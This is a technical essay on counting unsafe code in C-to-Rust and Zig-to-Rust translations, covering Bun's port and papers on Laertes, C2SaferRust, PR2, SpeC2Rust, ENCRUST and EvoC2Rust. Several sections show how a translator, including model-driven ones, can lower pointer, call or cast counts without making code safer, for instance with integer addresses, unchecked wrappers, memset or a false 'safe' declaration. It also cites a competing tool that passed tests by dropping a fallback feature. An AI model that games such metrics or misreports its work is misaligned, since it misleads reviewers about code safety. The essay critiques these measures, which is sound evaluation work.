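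Jarred wanted the Rust to look as if a tool had transpiled it from Zig, and planned to reduce the unsafe code after the first release. That release came on 20 August, when Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced it in *Bun 1.4*.

Before the release, Bun (2026) published an audit of the port's unsafe code, dated 21 May and labelled "AI generated". It counted 13,365 unsafe blocks with a single text search. Jarred's post of 8 July reports about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, which cover about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. The audit may have counted more than blocks, since a search for the bare keyword would also match unsafe functions. In mid-May, a commenter quoted in *AI and Rust triggers*, a FreeBSD forum thread, searched for `unsafe {` and found it on 10,428 lines. Code changes in the days between the two searches could also explain part of the difference between this count and the audit's.

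Jarred puts the share of code inside unsafe blocks at about 4%, although 27,000 divided by 780,000 is closer to 3.5%. Other reasonable denominators give 3% to 5%. The table takes its line totals from the same forum comment, and nobody appears to have checked them. The length of the Zig code comes from Jarred's post.

| Denominator | Lines | Share for 27,000 unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|
| All Rust lines, mid-May | 929,213 | 2.9% |
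| Rust lines in Jarred's post, July | about 780,000 | 3.5% |
| Rust without comments and blank lines, mid-May | 732,281 | 3.7% |
| Original Zig without comments | 535,496 | 5.0% |

These shares do not show whether the port reduced the amount of unsafe code, because Zig has no `unsafe` keyword and there is no earlier count to compare them with. The port did add some protection outside the unsafe blocks. Claude copied one indexing mistake from the Zig code, and it made the Rust program panic instead of writing past the end of an array. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had left out the check that catches this.

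According to Jarred, 78% of the unsafe blocks are one line long and contain a pointer from C++ or one call into a C library. If there are about 13,000 blocks, the other 22% contain roughly 17,000 lines, or about six lines each. Short blocks are easier to review but not necessarily less dangerous. One of the two most common patterns in Bun's audit is a cast that turns a read-only reference into a writable one. The cast takes only one line but can break the borrowing rules that the compiler relies on elsewhere in the program.

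#### The comparison with Deno

The audit also compares the number of unsafe sites per thousand lines of Rust in Bun and other JavaScript runtimes. Bun's figure is about 17 if we divide its 13,365 unsafe sites by the 780,000 lines in Jarred's post. Deno, one of the other runtimes, keeps the bindings to its JavaScript engine, V8, in a separate project called rusty_v8, while Bun keeps its bindings and runtime together. Bindings contain a lot of unsafe code because they consist largely of calls to foreign functions, so leaving them out lowers Deno's figure. But much of Deno's runtime is in TypeScript, which raises its figure because only lines of Rust are counted. The audit discloses both differences and leaves the conclusions to readers.

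A fairer comparison would include rusty_v8 in Deno's count, or leave the bindings out of both projects. It would still not measure how well either project wraps its unsafe code. A contributor to rusty_v8 argues in *Bun's Rust rewrite has been merged*, a forum thread started by tuananh, that Deno's developers have worked hard to keep unsafe code out of the interfaces they use. The contributor has also done paid work for Deno and acknowledges the bias.

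#### Fixing unsound functions before lowering the count

Bun's audit counts an unsafe site as fixed only if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour there in a release build, the version that users run. A wrapper that only hides the conditions for safe use does not qualify, so the version of `take` with a safe signature and a raw pointer would not count as fixed.

Debug assertions do not qualify either, because Rust removes them from release builds. Jarred's post describes an ordinary bug that this caused. Claude had translated a Zig assertion into Rust's `debug_assert!` with a necessary function call inside it. The call was missing from release builds, so automatic reloading of edited files stopped working in some projects. A null-pointer check inside `debug_assert!` would also be missing, leaving users unprotected.

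The first of the audit's eight proposed steps repairs safe functions that are already unsound, and it leaves the number of unsafe sites unchanged. A commenter in the thread that tuananh started describes one possible repair of this kind. A type in Bun stored data from a slice without recording how long the slice would live, so safe code could keep using the data after the program had freed it. Adding a lifetime to the type would make the compiler reject such uses. The unsafe block inside would not change, so counts of unsafe blocks and lines would stay the same despite the improvement.

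The other seven steps would move about 9,300 sites to safe code and leave about 4,000 unsafe. These figures are partly estimates, because the audit measured only the four largest of its 15 patterns site by site. Two classifiers independently judged samples of sites, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by checking the code. Seven weeks later, Jarred's post still gave a total of about 13,000, so most of the planned reduction did not yet show in the count.

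## Counting raw pointers and dereferences

A line inside an unsafe block may just add two numbers, so counting raw pointers measures the danger more directly than counting unsafe lines. Papers report two counts, raw pointer declarations and dereferences. Both start high in C2Rust's output, and a tool that replaces raw pointers with references or slices should lower them.

Later papers took both counts from the evaluation of Laertes, a tool that Emre and colleagues presented in 2021 together with their survey of twelve translated programs. They counted 15,185 declarations in addition to the 76,416 dereferences. The ratio between the two varies a lot by program. The game robotfindskitten had two declarations and 24 dereferences, while a URL parser had 79 declarations and 60 dereferences. One program, libxml2, accounts for about two-thirds of each total.

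### How a counter finds raw pointers

In Rust source, an asterisk can indicate multiplication, a raw pointer type such as `*mut i32`, or a dereference. A dereference is safe if it goes through a reference, as both uses of `*x` do in the version of `take` with a slice parameter. A parser that counted every dereference would give that version the same score as the original, so the counter needs the type of each dereferenced expression.

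The compiler works out these types, so careful counters use its data. Emre and colleagues converted each program to the compiler's High-Level Intermediate Representation and counted the nodes that dereference a raw pointer. Rustine, the translator in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, comes with a counter that works the same way. It counts expressions that apply the dereference operator to a raw pointer.

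Declarations are harder to define. A raw-pointer type can appear in a parameter, a return type, a struct field, a local variable or a cast, and the designer of a counter has to choose which of these to include. Rust also lets programmers omit the type of a local variable, so `let q = p.add(1);` can declare a raw pointer without containing `*mut` or `*const`. C2Rust writes such types out, but programmers usually don't. A counter that detects only written types may therefore miss more pointers in a rewritten program than in C2Rust's version, which makes the rewrite look better than it is.

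The Rustine paper also counts pointers in the original C. Across 23 programs, it reports that pointer declarations fell from 4,080 in C to 198 in Rust, and dereferences from 2,045 to 126. The C figure for dereferences is probably too low, because the search covers only the `*` operator, and C also dereferences pointers with `p[i]` and `p->field`. By this count, a small binary search tree program has no dereferences in C, yet C2Rust's translation of it has 29. C2Rust's output is a better baseline, since the same counter can measure both Rust versions.

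### Why most raw pointers are hard to remove

Emre and colleagues found five reasons why a pointer in translated code was raw:

- it was part of the program's public interface;
- it came from `malloc`;
- the program cast it to or from `void*`, C's pointer to data of any type;
- it went to or came from an external function;
- the program did arithmetic on it, which includes most array accesses.

For pointers with only the first two causes, a tool mainly has to work out how long the memory lives and who owns it. These pointers made up 9.5% of declarations and 10.0% of dereferences. About 77% of declarations and 81% of dereferences involved several causes. The mix of causes varies by program. In a library for analysing time series, 724 of the 866 declarations were raw only because of pointer arithmetic.

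Laertes handles the pointers that lack only ownership and lifetime information. It rewrites all of them as references and tries to compile the program. It then uses the compiler's errors to decide which references to turn back into raw pointers and which to replace with `Box`, a type that owns its memory. It keeps compiling and making these changes until there are no errors. In the worst case, every pointer becomes raw again and the output is the original program.

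Laertes converted most of the pointers it could handle, which suggested that many more could be converted if other tools removed the arithmetic, casts and external calls. In *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*, Emre, Boyland and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with a technique they call pseudo-safety, which replaces each of the other unsafe pointer behaviours with a stand-in that the borrow checker treats the same way. The stand-in uses the same objects and its result has the same lifetime, but it doesn't compute the right value. A pseudo-safe program is therefore useless to run, but it shows how many pointers a tool could convert if ownership and lifetimes were the only problem left. The rewriting also doesn't change the number of pointer declarations and dereferences.

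Even with the other causes gone, Laertes' method could convert only 12% of all pointers, mainly because of how it spread rawness through a program. When a program assigns one pointer to another, Laertes gives both the same type, so if one has to be raw, the other does too. In tmux, a terminal session manager, four raw pointers were enough to make 85% of the 4,635 pointers raw. An improved version accounts for the direction of each assignment, because a reference can safely become a raw pointer but not the other way round. This raised the share it could convert to 21%.

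Fully converting a raw pointer often requires converting every pointer connected to it by assignments. A tool that greatly lowers the count through edits confined to single functions has probably left raw pointers at those functions' boundaries, and the new code depends on them.

### What C2SaferRust and PR2 removed

C2SaferRust uses GPT-4o mini to rewrite C2Rust's output in units of at most 150 lines. Where possible, it processes each function before its callers, because a caller can't become fully safe while it still has to pass raw pointers. The model rewrites a function's signature and all its call sites together. If five attempts fail to compile or pass the tests, the tool restores the old code.

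The table shows the average reductions that Nitin and colleagues report for seven coreutils programs.

| Count | All functions | Functions that the tests ran |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-pointer declarations | 25% | 13% |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 22% | 13% |
| Unsafe lines | 24% | 14% |
| Type casts in unsafe code | 30% | 29% |

Both pointer reductions are about half as large in the functions that the tests ran. C2SaferRust doesn't rewrite struct definitions, so raw pointers in struct fields stay raw. Pointers that a C function needs also stay raw.

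Nitin and colleagues also compared C2SaferRust with Laertes on ten older benchmark programs. For one of them, a URL parser, the ranking depends on what is counted. Laertes reduced the dereferences from 60 to 2, while C2SaferRust left 51. But Laertes increased the unsafe lines from 845 to 1,002, while C2SaferRust reduced them to 702. Laertes also removed only five of the 79 declarations and increased the casts from 648 to 1,167.

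*PR2* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that works on one pointer at a time. A model determines whether the pointer owns its memory, whether it points to a single value or an array, and whether the program writes through it. A decision tree maps these answers to one of six replacement types, such as a slice or an optional `Box`. The tool changes function bodies but not signatures. On 28 C projects, it removed 2,057 of the local raw pointers, or 13.22%.

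This percentage can't be ranked against the others. The 21% from the pseudo-safety study is a share of all pointers, in programs that no longer work. Nitin and colleagues report that another tool, CROWN, converts about 37% of the mutable pointers that don't point to arrays.

Gao and colleagues formally define their goal as a new program that has fewer raw pointers than the old one, compiles, and gives the same outputs on the tests. A program that stored its pointers as integers would meet all three conditions. PR2's list of replacement types rules this out, but a replacement can still depend on a raw pointer.

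The paper's main example, `xstrtoimax`, reads a number from a string. In C2Rust's version, a local raw pointer `q` moves along the string `s`. PR2 replaces `q` with a slice. To build the slice, the new code measures the string with C's `strlen` and passes `s` and the length to `from_raw_parts`, a standard library function that makes a slice from a raw pointer. The new code improves on the old by handling a null `s`. But `s` is still a raw pointer, and if its string has no zero byte at the end, `strlen` reads past the end of the memory. The program has one fewer raw pointer, but part of the risk has moved to the line that builds the slice.

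### One program, several totals

In one of Nitin and colleagues' results, raw pointer declarations in the functions of `pwd` that the tests ran rose from 38 to 40, while dereferences fell from 85 to 74 and casts from 646 to 292. In the whole program, declarations fell from 164 to 129. Nitin and colleagues say the rise doesn't mean the program became less safe, because their counter includes only variable bindings. Casting a string to a raw pointer and passing it straight to a function leaves the count unchanged, but storing the pointer in a variable first raises it by one.

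A translator can also do the reverse, deleting a local pointer variable and repeating the expression `p.add(i)` wherever the variable appeared. The program still uses the same addresses but has one fewer pointer declaration.

The number of raw pointer declarations can change several times over depending on what is included. *SpeC2Rust* reports 1,019 declarations in C2Rust's version of `pwd`, about six times as many as Nitin and colleagues found. The two papers almost certainly measured the same code, because two of their figures match. *SpeC2Rust* lists 5,859 unsafe lines and an unsafe share of 71.70%. Nitin and colleagues give 5,859 lines as the length of the whole program, and count 4,201 of them, or 71.70%, as unsafe. The papers' dereference counts are also close, at 286 and 295. The declaration counts probably differ because one counter includes places that the other leaves out, such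 as casts. Dereferences seem safer for comparing papers, since there is less room to disagree about what one is.

The Rustine paper also says that C2SaferRust's counting script doesn't work with Rust 1.81 or later, and that its counts of unsafe lines, casts and calls miss code inside struct methods and complex statements. The paper's example is a statement that multiplies two values, each read through a raw pointer in its own unsafe block. If this is right, the script would give the same translation a lower score than a complete counter, and the error would favour rewritten code. C has no methods, so C2Rust's output consists mostly of plain functions, and a translator that moved unsafe code into methods would seem to have removed it.

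The Rustine paper doesn't show how large this error is in practice. Its table repeats Nitin and colleagues' figures for C2SaferRust's output, such as 81 declarations and 51 dereferences for the URL parser. For C2Rust's version, the table lists 133 dereferences instead of their 60, but the two teams may have measured different C2Rust translations.

### Removing the dereferences from `take`

Besides `add`, raw pointers have methods called `read` and `write`, which can do the work of the asterisks in `take`:

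```rust
unsafe fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += p.add(i).read();
        p.add(i).write(0);
    }
    s
}
```

The number of dereferences falls from two to zero, and the number of unsafe calls rises from two to four. The function still reads and writes the same memory, and it fails in the same way if `p` dangles or `n` is too large. A translator could make this change throughout a program with search and replace, and report that it had eliminated every raw-pointer dereference.

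Another rewrite builds a slice once, at the start of the function:

```rust
unsafe fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let xs = std::slice::from_raw_parts_mut(p, n);
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += xs[i];
        xs[i] = 0;
    }
    s
}
```

This version also has zero dereferences, but only one unsafe call. Rust now checks every index against `n`. The loop's indices all stay below `n`, so the check never fails. But if someone later changed the range to `0..=n`, which includes `n` itself, the program would panic instead of writing past the end of the array.

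The function still relies on the caller to pass a correct `p` and `n`. If the caller passes a length of 6 for an array of five integers, the slice has a length of six, and the bounds check doesn't stop the loop from overwriting whatever follows the array. The rewrite also requires `p` to be non-null, even when the length is zero, because `from_raw_parts_mut` does. C programs often pass a null pointer for an empty array. The original `take` does nothing in that case, but the slice version has undefined behaviour unless it checks for null first, as PR2's example does.

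Building the slice is therefore a modest improvement that needs some care, while switching to `read` and `write` is no improvement. Both versions have one raw pointer declaration and no dereferences. Reporting unsafe calls as well would distinguish them, since the `read` and `write` version has four and the slice version has one.

### Hiding the declarations

Both rewrites keep the parameter `p: *mut i32`, so the declaration count stays at one. To lower it, a translator can pass the address as an ordinary integer:

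```rust
unsafe fn take(p: usize, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += (p as *mut i32).add(i).read();
        (p as *mut i32).add(i).write(0);
    }
    s
}
```

A count of raw pointers in variables, parameters and struct fields is now zero, and a count that also includes casts is two. The code is now worse, because the signature no longer shows that `p` is an address, and a caller could pass a file size by mistake without a type error. Turning integers back into pointers also makes misuse harder for checking tools such as Miri to detect.

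The table counts casts separately from declarations and covers only the code inside `take`.

| Version of `take` | Declarations | Dereferences | Unsafe calls | Unsafe operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| `read` and `write` | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slice built inside the function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integer address with `read` and `write` | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slice parameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

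The last two versions have perfect scores on both pointer counts, even though the compiler checks everything in one and the other is at least as dangerous as the original.

A wrapper type can hide declarations across a whole program:

```rust
#[derive(Clone, Copy)]
struct Ints(*mut i32);

impl Ints {
    fn get(self, i: usize) -> i32 {
        unsafe { *self.0.add(i) }
    }
    fn set(self, i: usize, v: i32) {
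        unsafe { *self.0.add(i) = v }
    }
}
```

If 200 functions each take an `Ints` instead of a `*mut i32`, the 200 raw pointer declarations become one, in the wrapper's definition. The only dereferences left are the two inside `get` and `set`, however many places call these methods. Neither method checks anything or is marked `unsafe`, so safe code can use them to read or write any address. If Rustine's developers are right about C2SaferRust's script, the script would also leave the unsafe lines in these methods out of its total.

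Wrappers can also be good design. If `Ints` stored the array's length, checked each index and could only be created from a valid array that outlives it, all 200 functions would be safer, but the pointer counts would be the same as for the careless version. The standard library's wrapper `NonNull<T>` guarantees that an address isn't null, but not that the memory behind it is still in use. Programmers have good reasons to use it, but a counter that searches only for `*const` and `*mut` misses it.

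### What SpeC2Rust's zeros establish

*SpeC2Rust*'s translator scored zero for raw pointer declarations, raw pointer dereferences and unsafe lines on all eight projects. It first has a model write specifications of the C project, then generates Rust mainly from those. This may help explain the result, since *Beyond Source Code* also found far less unsafe code when a model worked from a description.

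The zero for unsafe lines is the most important of the three. Every dangerous version of `take` needs an unsafe function or block, so it would leave at least one unsafe line. The other two zeros would be much weaker evidence on their own. For example, Rustine's translation of libzahl, a library for very large integers, has only six raw pointer declarations and one dereference, but 1,731 unsafe lines.

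*SpeC2Rust* also seems to have counted broadly to get its zeros. It found many more declarations in `pwd` than Nitin and colleagues did, and it rated between 51% and 92% of C2Rust's code as unsafe, so its count must include the bodies of unsafe functions. If the count covered every file, the compiler has checked all the memory accesses in the translated code. That code can then cause undefined behaviour only through a fault in a library it uses or in the compiler.

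All eight projects are command-line programs. A library that C programs call has to accept raw pointers from them, and Emre and colleagues identified such public interfaces as one of the causes. The zeros don't show that the method could do the same for a library without changing how other programs call it.

They also don't show that the translations do what the C programs did. The projects have between 2 and 45 test cases each, and cflow, with almost 50,000 lines of C, has 15. A translator can remove a difficult pointer by leaving out the feature that needed it. *SpeC2Rust* gives an example from a competing tool, SmartC2Rust, whose version of `pwd` also has zero pointers and zero unsafe lines. When the system can't report the current directory, the C program climbs the directory tree to work out the path. SmartC2Rust replaced this fallback with a single call that asks the system for the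 current directory.

*SpeC2Rust* presents its translation as preserving the full algorithm, and the translation does contain the climb. But the printed code first requests the current directory from the system and returns an error if that fails, so the fallback fails in exactly the situation it exists for. The translation passed both `pwd` test cases, so they evidently don't cover this situation.

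## Counting unsafe calls and casts, and replacing code with calls to libc

Replacing the asterisks in `take` with `read` and `write` cuts its dereferences from two to zero but raises its unsafe calls from two to four. The rewrite therefore looks like an improvement by the pointer counts but not by a count of calls. Papers that count calls usually count type casts too. Both counts depend on whether they include only operations that need an unsafe context or every call or cast inside one.

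### Two ways to count calls

An unsafe call site is a place where the code calls an unsafe function. `take` has two, both calls to `add`. Nitin and colleagues count every function call inside an unsafe block, even if the called function is safe. They also count calls in the bodies of unsafe functions, as they do with unsafe lines. Adding `s = s.max(0);` to `take` leaves the number of unsafe call sites at two but raises their count to three, because `max` is a safe function called in the body of an unsafe one.

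Nearly every function in C2Rust's output is unsafe, so the broader count is close to the number of calls in the whole program. A tool can lower this count without removing any unsafe calls. Suppose an unsafe function makes nine safe calls and one unsafe call. Removing `unsafe` from the signature and wrapping only the unsafe call in an `unsafe` block lowers the count from ten to one, but the new signature may be unsound.

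The broader count can also rise while code improves. Nitin and colleagues measured CROWN, the tool that turns raw pointers into references, on an interpreter called lil. Dereferences fell 55%, from 1,668 to 756, but calls rose 87%, from 1,809 to 3,383. This is probably because C pointers can be null, so a tool has to replace them with optional references. Reading through an optional reference requires methods such as `as_deref` and `unwrap`, which are safe but are counted when called inside an unsafe function.

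C2SaferRust lowered the number of unsafe calls in the seven coreutils programs by only 8% on average, with reductions ranging from less than 1% in `pwd` to 14% in `head`. Nitin and colleagues attribute this to the model wrapping C functions in unsafe code instead of replacing them, as it does in `simple_cat`.

### Casts

A cast converts a value to another type, as in `p as *mut u8`. The Rust documentation does not list casts made with `as` among its unsafe operations, even when they convert between pointer types. The function `transmute`, which reinterprets the bytes of a value as another type, does need an unsafe context. It can turn the number 2 into an invalid `bool`.

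The "unsafe casts" in these papers are therefore mostly safe operations in unsafe code. *ENCRUST* probably used the same counter as Nitin and colleagues, who count all type casts in unsafe blocks, because both papers give the same numbers for C2Rust's coreutils output. *ENCRUST* describes its count more narrowly, as covering `transmute` calls and unsafe coercions.

That counter finds 3,116 casts in `cat`, a program with 192 raw pointer declarations. Many of the casts only convert integer constants, because C2Rust writes `0 as libc::c_int` where a plain `0` would do. C2SaferRust's version of `simple_cat` removes one of these casts, which makes the code easier to read and lowers the count by one without changing the risk. Removing a redundant cast rarely breaks a test, which may explain why casts, unlike raw pointers, fell almost as much in the functions that the tests ran as in the whole program.

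A few casts are dangerous, but a cast count gives them the same weight as harmless ones such as `0 as libc::c_int`. C programs sometimes store a function's address without its type, which in Rust looks like `f as *const ()`. If a translator later changes the parameters of `f` from raw pointers to slices, the cast still compiles, but any code that calls the stored address still passes the old arguments, which is undefined behaviour. The compiler doesn't catch this mistake, and tests can catch it only if they run the code that makes the call, so ENCRUST searches for these casts before it changes a function's signature.

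Raw pointers also have a `cast` method, so `p.cast::<u8>()` does the same as `p as *mut u8`. The standard library's source file *mut ptr* shows that the method is a safe function whose body is a single `as` cast. If a translator uses the method everywhere instead of `as`, a counter that looks for `as` finds no pointer casts. Each replacement adds one to the broader call count, but the number of unsafe call sites stays the same.

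### How ENCRUST's wrappers affect the counts

ENCRUST starts from C2Rust's output and translates one function at a time. GPT-4o splits each function into an inner function and a wrapper. The inner function does the work and takes safe types such as slices. The wrapper keeps the old name and raw-pointer signature, converts the arguments, and calls the inner function. Existing callers don't have to change, so ENCRUST can compile and test the whole program after each step. If five attempts fail, it restores the old function.

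A rule-based pass then deletes the wrappers and moves their conversions to the callers. It succeeded for 1,210 of 1,514 wrappers. In a second phase, an agent that can edit the whole codebase works on what is left, such as mutable globals and functions that the model failed to translate.

The evaluation covers 15 programs with 197,706 lines of C: the seven coreutils programs and eight libraries from the Laertes benchmark. The translations passed every test. However, the coreutils tests run only 314 of 1,210 functions, and ENCRUST discarded any library input that crashed the C program or gave varying output.

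The table gives the totals for the coreutils programs.

| Count | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | EvoC2Rust | ENCRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-pointer declarations | 1,572 | 1,191 | 588 | 829 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 3,471 | 2,716 | 2,385 | 1,489 |
| Unsafe lines | 50,668 | 38,947 | 26,975 | 25,724 |
| Casts in unsafe code | 27,647 | 19,282 | 13,530 | 10,626 |
| Calls in unsafe code | 10,414 | 9,594 | 6,375 | 9,336 |

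ENCRUST reduced dereferences by 55%, casts by 60% and calls by only 7%, according to the paper's text. These figures are close to the results after the first phase. The final totals in the table give reductions of 57%, 62% and 10%.

*ENCRUST* attributes the small drop in calls to the wrappers, since each one adds a call site. But most of the wrappers are gone by the end, and about 90% of the calls remain. The paper's own example, `gettext_quote`, suggests a second reason. In C2Rust's version, another function calls `gettext_quote` twice, passing a raw pointer to a string each time. After ENCRUST removes the wrapper, each call looks roughly like this:

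```rust
gettext_quote(unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(text) }, style)
```

`gettext_quote` is now a safe function, but there are still two unsafe call sites because the conversions call `CStr::from_ptr`, which is unsafe. If the caller is still an unsafe function, the broader count rises from two to four. A function with 20 callers would need up to 20 such conversions.

The new code is still better because `gettext_quote` no longer relies on a raw pointer being valid. Both strings in the example are constants that end in a zero byte, so the conversions are correct. The call count doesn't reflect this improvement. In `cat` as a whole, calls rose from 1,038 to 1,076 while dereferences fell from 317 to 170.

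Calls can also fall sharply, as in the compression library bzip2, where they dropped from 1,686 to 572 and dereferences dropped from 3,614 to 384. Across all eight libraries, calls fell by 18%.

### EvoC2Rust's lower counts

EvoC2Rust has the fewest declarations and calls in the table. ENCRUST's text says it also has fewer unsafe lines, but by the totals it has slightly more. None of EvoC2Rust's seven coreutils translations compiled in ENCRUST's runs, so its counts come from code that can't be run.

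EvoC2Rust omits functions that it cannot translate, which would lower its counts unfairly. ENCRUST says it filled these gaps with C2Rust's versions before counting, but the results for lil make this doubtful. Only 23% of EvoC2Rust's functions compiled, yet the translation has just 61 unsafe lines, compared with 5,416 in C2Rust's version. If C2Rust had supplied the other 77%, there would be thousands of unsafe lines. Either most of the functions that failed to compile must have been missing, or the count included the versions that didn't compile.

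*EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. In six industrial projects from Huawei, 93.84% of modules compiled, as did 75.61% in ten larger open-source projects. A module here is a function, a macro or a definition. EvoC2Rust first builds a skeleton of the project in which every function has a placeholder body. For the evaluation, Wang and colleagues inserted the translated modules one at a time and removed any that stopped the project from compiling.

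A rate of 93.84% therefore doesn't mean that a whole project works, since one missing function can break it. Separately, Wang and colleagues put each module into a finished Rust version of its project, and 89.53% of the modules passed the tests there.

The two evaluations also used different models. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for these results, while ENCRUST ran EvoC2Rust with GPT-4o. EvoC2Rust mainly supports C's standard library, and the coreutils programs also depend on operating system functions. *ENCRUST* attributes the failures to dependencies between functions going unchecked until the whole program is assembled. That explanation does not fit the step-by-step insertion that Wang and colleagues describe, so the ENCRUST evaluation may have omitted that step.

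EvoC2Rust's design would lower some counts even if every program compiled. It turns the C type `int *` into its own type `Ptr<i32>`, and C casts into calls to its own `cast` method, so a search for `*mut` finds no pointer declarations and a search for `as` finds no casts. Wang and colleagues report that about 97% of the generated code is outside unsafe functions and blocks. They explain that the low-level operations are in a fairly fixed set of unsafe blocks, whose share of the code shrinks as projects grow.

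They also say that `Ptr<T>` preserves C-like pointer semantics, including pointer arithmetic. If the type doesn't check each access, it has the same problem as the careless `Ints` wrapper, and none of the five counts would show it.

### Replacing a loop with `memset`

The C library function `memset` fills a stretch of memory with one byte value. Rust programs can call it through the `libc` crate, which declares the C library's functions for Rust. In `take`, it can do the zeroing:

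```rust
unsafe fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += *p.add(i);
    }
    libc::memset(p as *mut libc::c_void, 0, 4 * n);
    s
}
```

The number of dereferences falls from two to one. The number of unsafe calls stays at two, because a call to `memset` replaces one call to `add`. The function still overwrites the same memory and still depends on the caller for a valid `p` and `n`. A scanner that also checks the `libc` crate doesn't find the missing writes, because the crate only declares `memset` and its code is in the C library.

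The change also makes new mistakes possible. The length is now in bytes, so the programmer has to multiply `n` by the size of an integer. If someone later changes the array to 16-bit integers but forgets to change the 4 to a 2, `memset` clears twice as much memory as the array occupies. The code still compiles, because any pointer can be cast to `*mut c_void`. The original loop avoids this mistake because Rust works out the size from the pointer's type.

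Calling `memset` also makes it harder to add a bounds check. In the version of `take` that builds a slice inside the function, Rust checks the index in `xs[i] = 0`. `memset` takes an address and a length rather than a slice, so nothing checks whether the write stays inside the slice. The safe alternative is `xs.fill(0)`, which gets the length from the slice.

Other C functions can replace more code. A loop that copies an array with `*dst.add(i) = *src.add(i)` has two dereferences and two unsafe calls. Replacing the loop with one call to `memcpy` leaves no dereferences and one unsafe call. But it also adds a way to cause undefined behaviour, because `memcpy`, unlike the loop, requires that the two areas of memory do not overlap.

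`strcpy` doesn't take a length. It copies bytes until it finds a zero byte, however small the destination is. `qsort` sorts an array of any length in a single call, using a comparison function that the program supplies. The Laertes benchmark includes a short sorting program, also called qsort. C2Rust's translation of it has 11 dereferences and 21 calls in unsafe code. A translator could replace the sorting code with one call to the C library's `qsort` and a comparison function containing two dereferences.

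C2SaferRust's rewrite of `dot_or_dotdot` is a real case of the same kind, although the single call there is to Rust's standard library.

Calling `memset` can be reasonable. The C library's version is far better tested than most hand-written loops, and optimising compilers often turn zeroing loops into calls to `memset`, so two versions of a function can have different counts but nearly identical machine code. The only problem is that a single call can access any amount of memory, so fewer dereferences in the source don't mean fewer unchecked accesses.

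A translator can avoid the problem by providing Rust versions of common C functions. Wang and colleagues do this for `malloc`, `free` and `memcpy`, and say they prefer safe building blocks to Rust's own unsafe copying functions.

### Replacing `add` with `wrapping_add`

A call count can also fall without any help from C. Besides `add`, raw pointers have a method called `wrapping_add`, which computes the same address but is safe to call:

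```rust
unsafe fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += *p.wrapping_add(i);
        *p.wrapping_add(i) = 0;
    }
    s
}
```

The number of unsafe calls falls from two to zero, and both dereferences remain. The broader count stays at two because the calls are still inside an unsafe function.

With `add`, merely computing an address outside the array is undefined behaviour, unless it is the position directly after the end. `wrapping_add` allows the program to compute any address, as long as it doesn't use an invalid one to access memory. Comments in Android's copy of the standard library describe the same difference between two related methods, `offset` and `wrapping_offset`.

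In an issue opened with Rust's developers, steffahn (2020) describes a function that uses `wrapping_add` and `wrapping_sub` to move a pointer to a single byte 42 bytes forward and then 42 bytes back. Only the final dereference is in an unsafe block. According to the documentation quoted in the issue, the result of `wrapping_add` need not be in bounds but is "potentially hazardous to dereference".

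The change can therefore help a program that computes addresses it never uses. `take` dereferences every address it computes, so a dangling `p` or too large an `n` causes undefined behaviour in both versions. `wrapping_add` may also make the program slower, because the compiler can assume less when optimising.

### Declaring foreign functions safe

Until 2024, every call to a foreign function needed an unsafe context, even a call to the square root function `sqrt`, which is harmless for any number. According to LWN, simply letting programmers declare some of these functions safe would have broken Rust's guarantee that undefined behaviour can always be traced to incorrect unsafe code.

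The solution, described in the Rust Blog's *Rust 1.82.0* (2024), was to put the `unsafe` keyword on the block that declares the foreign functions. The person who writes the block is responsible for the declarations and can mark individual functions as `safe`, so their callers don't need `unsafe`. The Rust Project's *Unsafe extern blocks* gives an example that marks `sqrt` as safe but `strlen` as unsafe, since `strlen` needs a valid pointer. A function with neither mark is unsafe.

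The compiler cannot check these declarations, so it also accepts a false one:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    safe fn memset(dest: *mut c_void, c: c_int, n: usize) -> *mut c_void;
}
```

Any safe code in the program can now call `memset` with any address and length. If the program calls it in 100 places, the number of unsafe call sites falls by 100, and the callers may be able to drop their `unsafe` blocks too. The block that declares `memset` adds one `unsafe` keyword, however many functions it declares.

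The table compares the versions of `take` from this section, counting only the code inside the function. The fourth version combines `wrapping_add` with the falsely declared `memset`.

| Version of `take` | Dereferences | Unsafe calls | All calls in unsafe code | Casts | Unsafe operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| `memset` for the zeroing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
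| `wrapping_add` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| `wrapping_add` and "safe" `memset` | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slice parameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth version has only one unsafe operation, but it reads and overwrites the same memory as the original, with no added checks. The broader call count is a better measure here because it stays at two for all four dangerous versions. But that count would fall to zero if the translator also removed `unsafe` from the signature and wrapped only the dereference in an `unsafe` block.

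Marking a harmless function such as `sqrt` as safe also lowers the count, but this makes the count more accurate because the call was never dangerous. A reviewer looking for false declarations can start with the functions marked `safe` that take raw pointers. Most C functions with a pointer parameter read or write the memory it points to, so very few of them can be safe for every pointer. `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` should also catch the trick, because the Rust Project's proposal for the change makes the compiler's `unsafe_code` check apply to the block that declares the functions.

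C2SaferRust's results cannot involve such declarations, because the tool runs on a version of Rust from August 2022. Translators that use current versions can make them. Rust's 2024 edition also requires `unsafe` on every block that declares foreign functions, and on attributes such as `no_mangle`, which C2Rust puts on many of the functions it translates. Moving a translation to that edition can therefore add hundreds of `unsafe` keywords without changing the program's behavior.

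## cargo-geiger and other scanners, and what macros hide from them

Most of the counters described so far come from research on translators. Rust programmers also use general-purpose scanners, mainly to decide how carefully to check the crates their programs depend on. A research group can run one of these instead of writing its own counter, but the scanners read different forms of the code, and several miss unsafe code that macros generate.

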